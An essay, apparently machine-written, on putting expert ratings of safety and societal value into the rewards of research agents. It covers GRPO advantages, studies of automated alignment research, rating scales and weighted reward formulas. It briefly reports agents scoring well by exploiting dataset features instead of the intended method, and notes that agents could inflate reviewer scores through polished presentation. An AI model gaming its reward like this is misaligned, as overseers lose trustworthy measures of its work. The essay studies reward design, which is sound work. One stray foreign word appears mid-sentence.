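# Human ratings of safety and societal value as reward terms for automated research

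## What automated research is rewarded for, and what a value rating would add

A research agent is an AI system that proposes research ideas, runs experiments or writes up the results. Most consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a code editor and a web search. Developers improve these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. Training does not directly encourage or discourage anything the reward leaves out.

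Rewards for research agents are mostly based on things a computer can score easily, such as results on a benchmark (a standard test), predicted citations or a checklist. Research can score well on these without being worthwhile. This gap matters a good deal in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, because success there often means that something bad doesn't happen. One proposed correction is to add a value rating from expert reviewers to the reward. They would score each output for its safety value (how much it should reduce risks from AI, net of any risk it adds) or its societal value (its expected net benefit to people at large).

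### How a reward changes an agent

Much recent work on research agents uses a training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent receives one task and produces several outputs for it, say eight research ideas in answer to the same request. Each output gets a reward. The training program then works out each output's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average for the group. In the notation that Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, output $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

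$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Training raises the probability of the text in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Two brakes keep this stable: a cap on how much any one update can gain by shifting those probabilities, and a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model.

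If four outputs earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a benchmark, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Adding ten points to every reward would not change the advantages, because they depend only on differences within the group. A value rating can favour the more useful of several answers to one task, but if the task is pointless, all the answers get the same low rating and the advantages are zero. Ratings can therefore influence training most where the agent chooses its own questions.

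*Scientist World* (2026) is an example of training with an outcome reward, meaning a reward computed from a measurable result. Its agent proposes ideas for machine-learning tasks. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, trains the agent on 1,500 ideas with measured outcomes, comparing each idea with others for the same task. To test the agent, a single fixed model carried out its ideas on ten papers kept out of training. The median idea scored 41 on the study's scale before training, 84 after the agent had imitated worked examples, and 106 after reinforcement learning. Training with an outcome reward therefore makes agents better at what the reward measures.

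### What present rewards measure

Two 2026 studies from Anthropic come closest to automating safety research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Claude models the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The agents were scored on "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% right and the strong model gets 75%, but would have got 80% if trained on correct answers, the score is 0.75. Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

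In the other study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts). The evaluator uses three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, it computes the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method closes. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. A separate check rejects methods that damage the model's general abilities.

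Neither study describes training the agents themselves. The agents read their scores and try again, so the score guides a search. But the score defines success as a training reward would, and anyone who wanted to train such agents could use it as the reward.

The results of Chen and colleagues are a fair reason not to dismiss benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, though optimising a single benchmark did not generalise in this way. But we cannot tell from the score whether these were the right ten problems. The researchers picked failures partly because public benchmarks for them already exist, and they set aside work such as supervising systems whose output people cannot check. An agent that optimises this score has no reason to work on problems the score does not measure.

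Wen and colleagues describe a project that scored well but has so far had little safety value. One of their agents' better ideas recovered 0.78 of the performance gap. When the team moved it to Anthropic's production training system and a much larger Claude model, the best configuration gained half a point on the held-out test, which is within the noise. They suspect that their own port of the idea was at fault, and they had tried only one simple way of reading out the larger model's preferences, so the idea may still work. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets in which they arose. On the mathematics and coding tasks, the agents went further and found ways to score well without using the weak teacher at all. In one case, they grouped computer programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were usually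 correct, which helps the score but doesn't help with supervising stronger systems.

Citations are a different kind of measure, and they at least come from people. Tong and colleagues used 2.1 million papers to build 720,341 pairs, each matching two papers from the same field and period, one of which had clearly more citations. They trained a model, the judge, to pick the more cited paper from titles and abstracts. They then trained a second model to propose research ideas. It produced a group of ideas for each starting paper, the judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. When three other language models judged which of two ideas had more potential impact, they chose the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea over the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) reports a similar gain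 from training against a learned reward for impact. Nobody has carried out the ideas in Tong and colleagues' study, so the result shows agreement among models about which ideas look promising.

Tong and colleagues call citations an imperfect form of feedback because they are slow to accumulate for some important papers and subject to biases that the study's controls cannot fully remove. I see a more basic problem in their results. The judge that supplied the reward also picked the paper with more online attention in 82.6% of test pairs, and the one with better peer-review scores in 79.4%.

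Citations, attention and reviewers' esteem are evidently correlated, and harmful work can earn all three. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025), a proposal to award academic prestige by measured influence, concedes that work can score highly on such a measure and still have a negative net effect on society.

Rubrics, or marking schemes, come closer to what a human reviewer does. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract from each of a set of published papers a research goal and ten requirements that a good plan for it should meet. The agent sees only the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the starting model marks the plan against the rubric, and the reward is mainly the share of requirements met. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals. The rubric measures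 how well a plan serves its goal, and the researchers deliberately leave judgements of novelty and value to whoever sets that goal. The closest criterion to value is "no ethical issues", one of seven general guidelines, and a sound plan for a useless study would meet it.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) uses rubrics to train an agent that reproduces figures from published papers. The five criteria cover the match to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, fidelity of the experiment, use of computing time and scientific integrity. Integrity matters for safety work too, but none of the five covers whether the result was worth reproducing. In both rubric studies, human experts check the machine judge or compare the finished agents, but they never supply the reward.

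### Putting the reviewer's score into the reward

The proposal gives experts that role by adding, in its simplest form, a weighted value rating to the outcome reward. Suppose reviewers rate the safety value of the four outputs from before, which had benchmark rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, at 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With equal weights, the totals are 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9. The group average is 1.0, so training now makes outputs like the one with the best benchmark result rarer and encourages outputs like the one with the worst.

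Researchers have already trained agents on human ratings of research ideas, though not on ratings of safety or societal value. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, according to how much they liked them. For each researcher, the team trained a model to predict the ratings and used its predictions as the main term in the reward for an idea-writing agent. Each researcher then compared the agent's ideas, unlabelled, with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One preferred the agent's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, margins small enough to arise by chance. The experiment does show that two raters and fairly small models are enough to build the whole process, from collecting ratings to updating the agent.

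The ratings conveyed researchers' personal taste. A researcher may like an idea because it is clever or close to their own work, and the rating form did not separate these reasons from an expected benefit to anyone. The closest experiment on safety research, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), trains a model to write plans for alignment experiments but uses another language model in place of the human expert. No laboratory appears to have published a training run in which human ratings of safety or societal value formed part of a research agent's reward.

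### Why anyone would want this

The case for adding value ratings is that safety research is hard to evaluate. Progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in measurable results such as sales or benchmark scores, and a company that backs the wrong idea can usually try another. Some safety research also gets good feedback. For example, an experiment can show whether a method reduces deception. But no experiment or proof can settle other questions, such as whether a given threat is realistic or whether a method will still work on systems far more capable than any available for testing. Researchers have to answer these mostly through careful human judgement. If agents train only on work that computers can score, they will probably get better at that work first, and safety research may fall behind capabilities research just as the latter speeds up. Value ratings would let agents also train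 on work that needs human judgement to evaluate.

Like every other field, safety research relies on experienced people's guesses about which work will matter. A drug developer cannot wait for a clinical trial between training steps, and even in machine learning, a gain on a small test may vanish in a full-sized model. AI companies that want useful agents for biology or engineering therefore have a commercial reason to learn how to train on such guesses, and safety research could use the methods they develop. The comparison with other fields seems right for the early stages of evaluation but weaker for the last one. People who overrate a drug find out when it fails its trial, but a reviewer who overrates a safety argument may not learn of the mistake until it is too late for the correction to help.

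Chen and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. They regard their ten problems as comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks fixed in advance decide whether a method works. If open-ended human judgement decided instead, flaws in that judgement could let an agent's mistakes pass unnoticed. This is a strong reason to keep outcome rewards wherever good ones exist, but some problems have none, and someone still has to choose the benchmarks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats the choice of research objectives as a political and ethical decision that an AI system should not make alone, and would give affected communities a part in it. Expert ratings would keep people involved in that decision, although a panel of specialists represents only a narrow part of the public.

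A value rating faces three difficulties, and the first is noise. Experts disagree about research even on questions simpler than its value to society. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalyzed expert novelty ratings for 98 research proposals and found a correlation of only 0.26 between one half of the reviewers' scores and the other. Advantages are computed from differences in reward between outputs for the same task, so if a lenient reviewer rates one output and a harsh reviewer rates another, training can push both in the wrong direction.

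Expert time is also scarce. Gu and colleagues' agent writes eight ideas for each of 324 training requests, or 2,592 ideas in a single pass, which is more than either researcher rated in the whole study. Reading a finished project takes far longer than reading an idea. Any large training run would therefore need a proxy reward model that predicts the reviewers' scores, and the agent would train on those predictions instead of the experts' own ratings.

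The last difficulty would remain even with unlimited and perfectly consistent reviewers. Reviewers see a write-up, so training encourages whatever raises their scores, whether that is better research or a better case for why the research matters. An agent can usually change how it presents a project much more easily than it can find a more valuable one. Gu and colleagues expected such problems from their own agent, including polished descriptions, repackaged literature and claims about experiments that nobody had run.

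## What reviewers score when they rate safety value or societal benefit

Two experts can score the same research output very differently because they are answering different questions. One may be judging how well the researchers did the work, and the other how much effect it will have. Designers of a rating form therefore need to define value exactly before they choose a scale.

### Value compared with what would have happened anyway

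Let $U$ measure how well things go. For safety value, $U$ rises as the risk from AI falls. For societal value, $U$ is the wellbeing of people at large. The value of a research output $x$ is then

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}[U \text{ with } x] - \mathbb{E}[U \text{ without } x]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Because of the subtraction, an output earns credit only for the difference it makes. If another team would have published the same result a month later, its value is the benefit of having it a month sooner. The value can also be negative. Suppose a new test for dangerous abilities lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points because developers catch problems earlier, but raises it by 0.05 points because the test also helps them build more powerful systems. Its safety value is −0.02 points. A rating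 form therefore needs negative scores for harmful work, with zero for work that changes nothing.

Raters don't all use this definition unless they are told to. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) had six people value research documents, and some were confused about what "value" meant. He decided that in future he would have everyone use the same one of three definitions: counterfactual value (the difference defined above), total value (which ignores what would have happened otherwise) or Shapley value (which divides the credit for a joint result among its contributors).

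The choice between counterfactual value and Shapley value matters when outputs overlap. Suppose two teams report the same security flaw, and either report would have been enough to get it fixed. Each report has a counterfactual value of zero given the other, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. A research agent that writes eight ideas for one request may well propose the same good idea twice. Reviewers should therefore compare each output with a world that contains none of the others, or both copies will score zero.

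Reviewers don't need to describe that baseline world accurately, because an error in the baseline that affects every output equally cancels out of the advantages. They do need to account for the chance that somebody else would have done the work, since it varies from output to output. A reviewer who ignores it will overrate work on popular topics.

### Why quality and novelty are not enough

Safety value is distinct from quality, novelty and chance of success. Suppose an agent discovers a new way to make chatbots give instructions for building weapons. The method works on every major model, the experiments are sound and nobody has a defence. Reviewers would rightly rate this work highly for quality and novelty, and it has already succeeded. But if publishing it helps attackers more than it helps developers, its safety value is negative. Conversely, repeating an old experiment isn't novel,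 but if companies rely on the original result to decide whether a system is safe, finding out that it was wrong could be very valuable.

Likelihood of success does belong in the value of a proposal, but as a weight. If a project succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$V = p\,V_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{failure}}$$

A project with a 10% chance of gaining 50 units and a 90% chance of losing 1 has an expected value of 4.1. Adding a separate feasibility score would count the probability of success twice and push agents towards low-risk, minor projects.

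Reviewers can easily overlook the value of research whose hypothesis fails. In a comment on Sempere's post, David Reinstein objects to valuing research as the probability that a claim is true times its value if true. He points out that good research mostly narrows uncertainty, so its value depends on how much the new information improves decisions. A careful experiment that finds no effect can be valuable if it stops others from relying on that effect.

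### How the form shapes the reward

Developers first have to choose whether reviewers see proposals or finished work. A score for a proposal is a forecast, so it rewards promising choices but also plans that would have failed. A score for finished work reflects the experiments' results, though most of the consequences are still to come. It also reflects luck, since a poorly chosen project that happens to succeed will score higher than a sensible one that fails.

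Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, asked for estimates of the grants' value four years after they were made, partly because some information about their success was available by then. Training requires ratings sooner than that, so even ratings of finished work will have to be partly forecasts.

Reviewers can give one overall score or several separate ones. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has changed its number of review criteria repeatedly, from one in 1951 to five in 1967, eleven in 1974, four in 1981 and two after a task force of 1995–97, according to a timeline from the National Science Board (2026). Separate scores for benefit and harm would make reviewers think about harm and show developers why an output scored badly.

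The method of combining separate scores changes what the agent learns. If an output scores 1 for clarity, 1 for correctness and 0 for importance, the average is 0.67 and the product is 0. Averaging lets an agent make up for a lack of importance with qualities that are easier to produce. Multiplying prevents this, but it only makes sense for scores that cannot be negative, so harm would have to be subtracted separately.

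Reviewers can also compare outputs in pairs instead of scoring each alone. If the reward is the share of comparisons won, as in Tong and colleagues' training on citations, four outputs worth 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 units receive rewards of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The rewards would be the same if the best output were worth 4. Simple comparisons show which output is better but not by how much, so the agent has no extra incentive to look for the rare project worth hundreds of ordinary ones.

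Asking for ratios ("how many times as valuable is this one?") preserves how far apart the items are in value. QURI, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which ran both of Sempere's experiments, makes a good case for ratios with an example about money. Nobody knows precisely how much wellbeing a dollar buys, so an estimate might range from 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life for one dollar, and from 0.005 to 500 minutes for five. If we treat the two estimates as independent, we get about a one-in-three chance that one dollar is better than five. Yet anyone can say that five dollars are worth about five times as much as one, because the two estimates share the same sources of error.

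Reviewers can often judge the relative value of research outputs on the same task without knowing the absolute value of any of them. A reviewer may have no idea how much improving lie detection for AI systems would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but still be fairly sure that one lie detector is three times as useful as another. The ratio is more relevant because training compares outputs within a group.

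Ratios fail when values can be negative. If two outputs are worth −6 and −3 units, their ratio is 2, which suggests that the first is twice as valuable when it is actually twice as harmful. QURI acknowledges that a single ratio handles zeros and negative numbers badly, and suggests storing both values instead, which preserves their signs. Sempere had the same problem with the AI safety grants. He had planned to combine estimates with a geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers), but this failed where some estimates were positive and others negative.

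### Six researchers and fifteen documents

Sempere's first experiment is the most direct test of whether experts can put numbers on the value of research. His six participants all worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources. Each spent one to two hours valuing 15 documents, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory.

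An app showed the documents in pairs and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. It chose the pairs with merge sort, a standard sorting procedure that needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons for 15 items. Sempere gave one paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, the value 1 and expressed the others relative to it. Where several chains of comparisons linked a document to the reference paper, he took the geometric mean of the values they implied. For example, if three chains imply that a document is worth 60, 20 and 25 times as much as the reference, its value is about 31.

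The participants put the documents in fairly similar orders, with some exceptions. One participant, for example, rated a piece of his own much higher than others did, though he was at the low end for another piece he had written. Participants agreed less on how much more valuable one document was than another. Sempere reports that one researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the best document was worth about 126,000 times as much as the worst. Another's spanned 12.6 orders, a factor of about four trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders.

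Such numbers can come from multiplying a few smaller factors. A reply below the post, signed Gavin, defends a gap of eleven orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and the book *Superintelligence*, on the grounds that the entry has 100,000 times fewer readers, concerns an issue more than 1,000 times less important and contains 1,000 times fewer new points. Together, these give a factor of 100 billion. Disagreements multiply too, so two people who differ by a factor of ten on each of the three estimates will differ by a factor of 1,000 on the result.

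Individuals also contradicted themselves. One participant judged document M twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. That makes M 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Another participant tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but the ratio between two of his documents was either 10 or 50,000, depending on which of his comparisons were used to calculate it.

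Participants spent only an hour or two on 15 documents, and Sempere thinks more time would have made their answers more consistent. Linch Zhang, one of the participants, commented that most of the impact of research depends on whether quite specific things happened, such as a funder making a better decision because of a report. He said he had very little intuition about this for work he hadn't thought about deeply. Reviewers of an agent's output will usually have the same problem, and they will be rating the work before its effects are known.

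The experiment on grants gave six researchers more help. They received a briefing on nine grants, estimated the grants' values by two methods, gave a best guess and then discussed their differences for an hour. Before the discussion, even one person's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. Afterwards, the group mostly agreed. Sempere treats this as weak evidence of accuracy, since people can converge by sharing facts or by giving in to social pressure. Many researchers placed most of the total value in a single grant, and the group still disagreed about whether some grants had done harm.

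### Turning inconsistent ratios into one scale

Contradictory comparisons can still yield a usable scale. Ryan Carey, commenting on the first experiment, suggested placing every document on a logarithmic scale so that the gaps between documents match the stated ratios as closely as possible. (Jonas Moss announced a separate post on the statistics of such comparisons in the same thread.) Let $r_{ij}$ be the stated ratio of document $i$'s value to document $j$'s, and let $\beta_i$ be the logarithm of document $i$'s value. Each answer is then a difference plus an error,

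$$\log_{10} r_{ij} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

and the best scale is the one that minimises the sum of the squared errors. One document has to be fixed at $\beta = 0$, because multiplying every value by the same number leaves the ratios unchanged.

If the participant with the 400 and the 33 had made only those four comparisons, the chain from J to M would add up to 2.60 in base-10 logarithms and the direct answer would be 1.52, a discrepancy of 1.08. Least squares spreads this evenly over the four answers, 0.27 to each, and puts M at 62 times the value of J. Sempere's geometric mean would weight the chain and the direct answer equally and give 115. The least-squares figure is closer to the direct answer because the chain combines the errors of three judgements.

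The fit also measures how consistent a rater's answers are. An error of 0.27 means that each answer is off by a factor of about 1.9. The fit doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a rater with consistent prejudices would fit perfectly. Neither the ratios nor the method can represent a document worth zero or less.

### What a five-point scale loses

Most review forms have a much narrower range of scores than this. Suppose four research outputs are worth 1, 10, 100 and 10,000 units, and reviewers score them on a linear scale from 1 to 5, where 5 stands for 10,000. The three weaker outputs all round to 1. The best output still gets a higher score, but in a group without it, every output gets the same score, so the agent learns nothing from differences in value of up to a hundredfold.

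If each extra point stands for a tenfold increase in value, the scores become 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the weaker outputs are distinguishable again. However, this scale undervalues risky research when reviewers score finished work. A project with a 1% chance of being worth 10,000 units and a 99% chance of being worth 1 has an expected value of about 101, but such projects average only 1.04 points. A safe project that is always worth 10 units scores 2, so training would favour it although it is worth only about a tenth as much. Reviewers who score proposals can avoid this by estimating the expected value before converting it to points.

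Five points may still be too few. To cover the narrowest range in Sempere's experiment, each step would have to represent a factor of 19. To cover the widest, the factor would be about 1,400, so two documents could get the same score even if one was worth a thousand times as much as the other.

These ranges may exaggerate the problem. In another comment on the experiment, Hauke Hillebrandt cited an essay arguing that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and probably by less than a factor of five within one field. Eight answers to the same research request should also differ less in value than a forum comment and Shannon's paper. If the real differences are that small, a five-point scale loses little information.

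Harm remains a problem on any scale that starts at 1, because useless work and dangerous work share the lowest score. The scale from −2 to 2 in Gu and colleagues' study has the right shape, though negative numbers there meant only that the researcher disliked an idea. A scale could cover both harm and large differences by using

$$s(v) = \text{sign}(v)\,\log_{10}(1+|v|)$$

which turns values of −99, 0 and 9,999 units into scores of −2, 0 and 4. Reviewers would have to agree on what one unit is, which ratios had allowed them to avoid.

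### What funders learned from scoring societal benefit

For decades, research funders have asked reviewers to score benefits to society. The NSF judges proposals on "intellectual merit", the potential to advance knowledge, and "broader impacts", which Mathematica's *Broader Impacts Focus Group Interview Protocol* describes as the potential to contribute to society and achieve specific, desired outcomes. The broader impacts criterion dates from 1997. *NSF broader impacts criterion*, a history by CSID, a centre for the study of interdisciplinary research, recounts that many applicants and reviewers ignored it at first.

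Reviewers at the National Science Foundation (NSF) have still not fully accepted broader impacts as a criterion. Watts, George and Levey (2015), in *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*, found that reviewers in that division had paid broader impacts less attention than intellectual merit. When the National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF policy, surveyed the agency's staff, 61% said they gave more weight to intellectual merit and only 5% to broader impacts. While 96% found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, only 53% found it clear for broader impacts. Reviewers giving an agent's research an overall score would probably also favor scientific quality, because they know how to judge it.

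Part of the confusion is about what reviewers should score. The NSF's examples of broader impacts include education, public engagement and a more diverse scientific workforce, as well as national security and wellbeing. A researcher can therefore earn credit for visiting schools, whether or not the research itself benefits anyone. The National Science Board has proposed renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits", which would be clearer, but reviewers would still need to know whether to score the research or the activities around it.

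Another choice is who decides what counts as a benefit. CSID's *Comparative Assessment of Peer Review*, which compared how funders handle societal impact, concluded that researchers should stay free to propose their own impacts instead of choosing from a fixed list of national needs. That makes sense for scientists, who often see uses that a committee would miss, but it is riskier for an agent in training, because the agent would help choose the standard for its own reward.

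Panels also score inconsistently. *A Review of Funder Instructions and Grant Reviewer Practices* (Chandler, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), which examined for the NSF how other funders assess proposals, found that the reliability of reviewers' scores was low across six large studies. It also found that reviewers of intellectual merit consider both the plan and its possible results, while reviewers of broader impacts focus on the results and pay less attention to how the project would achieve them. A form with a section for promised benefits therefore invites applicants to promise large ones.

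Detailed criteria help reviewers agree on some parts of the judgement. In *The Reliability and Validity of the ARIS Broader Impacts Rubric*, Iverson, O'Connell and colleagues had 20 researchers score four broader impacts plans on 16 criteria. The reliability of the group's average score was 0.97 for the timeline and 0.92 for the plan's evaluation methods, but only 0.57 for links to the NSF's target outcomes and 0.42 for whether the plan suited the people it was meant to serve. One participant admitted that if a plan for an unfamiliar audience "just smelled funny", they might mark it down without checking the justification line by line.

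These figures are for the average of 20 scores, which is much more reliable than a single reviewer's score. The standard formula for converting the reliability $R$ of an average of $k$ scores to that of a single score is $R/(k-(k-1)R)$. It gives about 0.62 for the timeline and 0.06 for links to outcomes. With only four plans, these estimates are imprecise, but the pattern makes sense because reviewers can see whether a plan has a timeline but have to predict whether it will do any good. The participants also struggled to weigh the criteria against one another when they needed a single score. Because the 16 criteria apply to plans, high agreement would not show that the promised benefits occurred.

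### Rating arguments when nobody knows the answer

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a form for rating arguments about questions that no experiment can settle. Each item pairs a short text arguing for a claim, called the position, with a critique of that text. The dataset has 951 rated critiques on topics including AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Language models wrote about half of them. Raters aren't told where a critique came from, but they can often tell from the style.

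Reviewers give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. *Centrality* is how much of the position would fail if the attacked claims were false, and *strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the fraction by which the critique should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. For example, if a conclusion follows from either of two independent premises, each 50% likely, it is 75% likely. Refuting one premise lowers this to 50%, a reduction of a third, so the centrality of that attack is about 0.33.

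The other scores cover *correctness* (the share of the critique that is true), *clarity*, *dead weight* (material that adds nothing) and whether the critique sticks to a *single issue*. Scoring correctness separately is useful because a critique can be entirely correct without weakening its target. For the *overall* score, raters start from the product of centrality and strength, then adjust for insight, errors and poor writing. Cooper and colleagues also use this product to compare raters, since people often disagree about whether a critique is a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one, but agree on how much it achieves.

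The formula for comparing two sets of ratings gives half the weight to the difference in overall scores, a fifth to the difference in the product, and the rest to differences in the remaining scores. If the human rater found the critique unclear, only clarity and the overall score count, because the other scores mean little when the rater can't tell what the critique claims. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) has since used the same form and formula to test how closely a language model's ratings match a human's.

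In a test on 52 critiques, several raters scored independently and then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. On the weighted measure, where 0 is perfect agreement, their first scores were 0.08 to 0.13 from the final average, and their last scores were 0.06 to 0.07 from it. That average includes each rater's own final scores, which pulls it toward them. To guard against conformity, Cooper and colleagues told raters to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument itself.

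Most large disagreements came from different readings of the texts or different views on how much detail a refutation needs, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. One that remained was over a critique of the claim that poverty does not limit freedom. The critique depends on whether an example feels convincing, and its overall scores in the dataset range from 0.35 to 0.78.

This is far better agreement than Sempere found, but the task is easier because raters judge an argument rather than a conclusion. Cooper and colleagues designed the form around the idea that people can judge an argument more reliably than the conclusion of a debate. They report that raters with opposite views on a conclusion could agree closely on the strength of a critique. Safety value is a conclusion about what a piece of work will do in the world. Centrality measures only how much a claim matters to the position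 under attack, so a decisive critique of a position that nobody acts on can score 1 overall and have almost no safety value. To rate value, reviewers would also have to score how much the question matters, and they would have no argument on the page to check for that score.

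## How a score becomes part of the reward

The training program turns the reviewers' scores into one advantage for each output. It rescales the scores, combines them across reviewers, incorporates the outcome reward, and compares the result with those of the other outputs in the group. Each step can change which research the agent learns to do, even if the reviewers' scores stay the same.

### From several scores to one rating

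A score $q$ on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes a number from 0 to 1 through

$$s = \frac{q-1}{4}$$

so that 1 becomes 0, 3 becomes 0.5 and 5 becomes 1. If the program later adds $s$ to the outcome reward, this step matters less than one might expect. Subtracting 1 from every score leaves the advantages unchanged, and dividing by 4 only changes the units of the weight on $s$. If the program multiplies instead, the position of zero matters a great deal.

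The formula treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Developers who doubt this can use ranks instead of raw scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that sorts the outputs in a group by reward and gives them evenly spaced values, for example from −1 to 1. The argument for GOPO is that reward models learn from comparisons of the form "A is better than B", so the gaps between their scores have no fixed meaning. This argument is weaker when human reviewers use a scale with defined steps. Ranks also don't show when one project is far better than the others.

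The next step is to combine the reviewers' scores. If three reviewers give an output 5, 5 and 1, the mean is 3.67, the median is 5 and the minimum is 1. Using the minimum gives every reviewer a veto. This makes sense for a separate question about serious harm, because one reviewer may have noticed a danger that the others missed. For ratings of general value, it would favour work that nobody objects to.

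If the same people rate every output in a group, a harsh reviewer lowers all the scores equally, and the harshness cancels out of the advantages. If different people rate different outputs, the program can subtract each reviewer's average from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. This only works if reviewers receive work of similar quality, so developers should assign outputs at random. Averaging scores across reviewers reduces random error in $s$, but not errors that all reviewers share.

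### Adding, multiplying or setting a minimum

Let $o$ be the outcome reward and $s$ the rescaled value rating. The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

$$R = o + w\,s$$

where $w$ is a number the developers choose. They could instead set a threshold,

$$\text{maximise } o \quad \text{subject to } s \ge s_{\min}$$

or use a product,

$$R = o \cdot s$$

These rules can choose different winners from the same four projects:

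| Project | Outcome $o$ | Reviewers' score | $s$ | Sum, $w=0.5$ | Sum, $w=0.7$ | Sum, $w=1$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 0.25 | **1.025** | 1.075 | 1.15 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.975 | **1.125** | 1.35 | **0.45** |
| C | 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | **1.4** | 0.4 |

Under the weighted sum, A has the highest reward if $w$ is below 0.6, B if it is between 0.6 and 0.8, and D if it is above 0.8. Going from A to B lowers the outcome by 0.3 and raises the rating by 0.5, which increases the reward if $w$ exceeds 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Going from B to D lowers the outcome by 0.2 and raises the rating by 0.25, so the next switch is at 0.2/0.25, or 0.8.

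Choosing $w$ therefore determines how much outcome the developers will trade for rated safety. At $w=0.7$, one extra point on the reviewers' form is worth 0.175 of outcome. If $o$ is the success rate on a benchmark, the developers have decided to give up 17.5 percentage points of success for one point of rated safety value. Leaving $w$ at 1 is also a decision, because it raises that figure to 25 percentage points.

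Project C never wins, whatever the weight, although no other project beats it on both measures. This is because an even mixture of A and B would have the same average rating as C and a higher average outcome (0.75 against 0.7). A weighted sum never selects compromises of this kind, but a threshold can. If the minimum rating is 3, C wins.

A minimum score of 4 excludes A and C, and B beats D on outcome. D's extra point doesn't count, because a threshold gives no credit for value above the minimum. A threshold therefore suits a requirement such as "this work must not add risk", but it works much less well in a search for unusually valuable research, because the agent has no reason to look for anything better than a 4.

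The product also ranks B first, but it puts D second. It trades outcome for safety at a rate of $o/s$, which is 3.6 for A and only 0.4 for D, so a better rating counts most where the rating is low. The reward is 0 if the score is 1, however good the outcome, or if the outcome is 0. The второй case is a serious drawback for research, because a careful experiment that finds no effect might have an outcome of 0 and would get no reward even if reviewers gave it a 5. The ranking also depends on which score counts as zero. Multiplying by the original scores from 1 to 5 would give 1.8, 2.4, 2.1 and 2.0, which moves C ahead of D.

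### Precedents in chatbot training

Developers have used all three forms to make chatbots safer. In 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described a weighted sum that OpenAI had tested on models of up to about the size of GPT-4. A language model judged simple statements about each reply, such as whether it contained an apology or criticised the user. The reward was

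$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is a helpfulness score from a model trained on human comparisons, and $\phi_i$ is usually the probability that statement $i$ is true of the reply.

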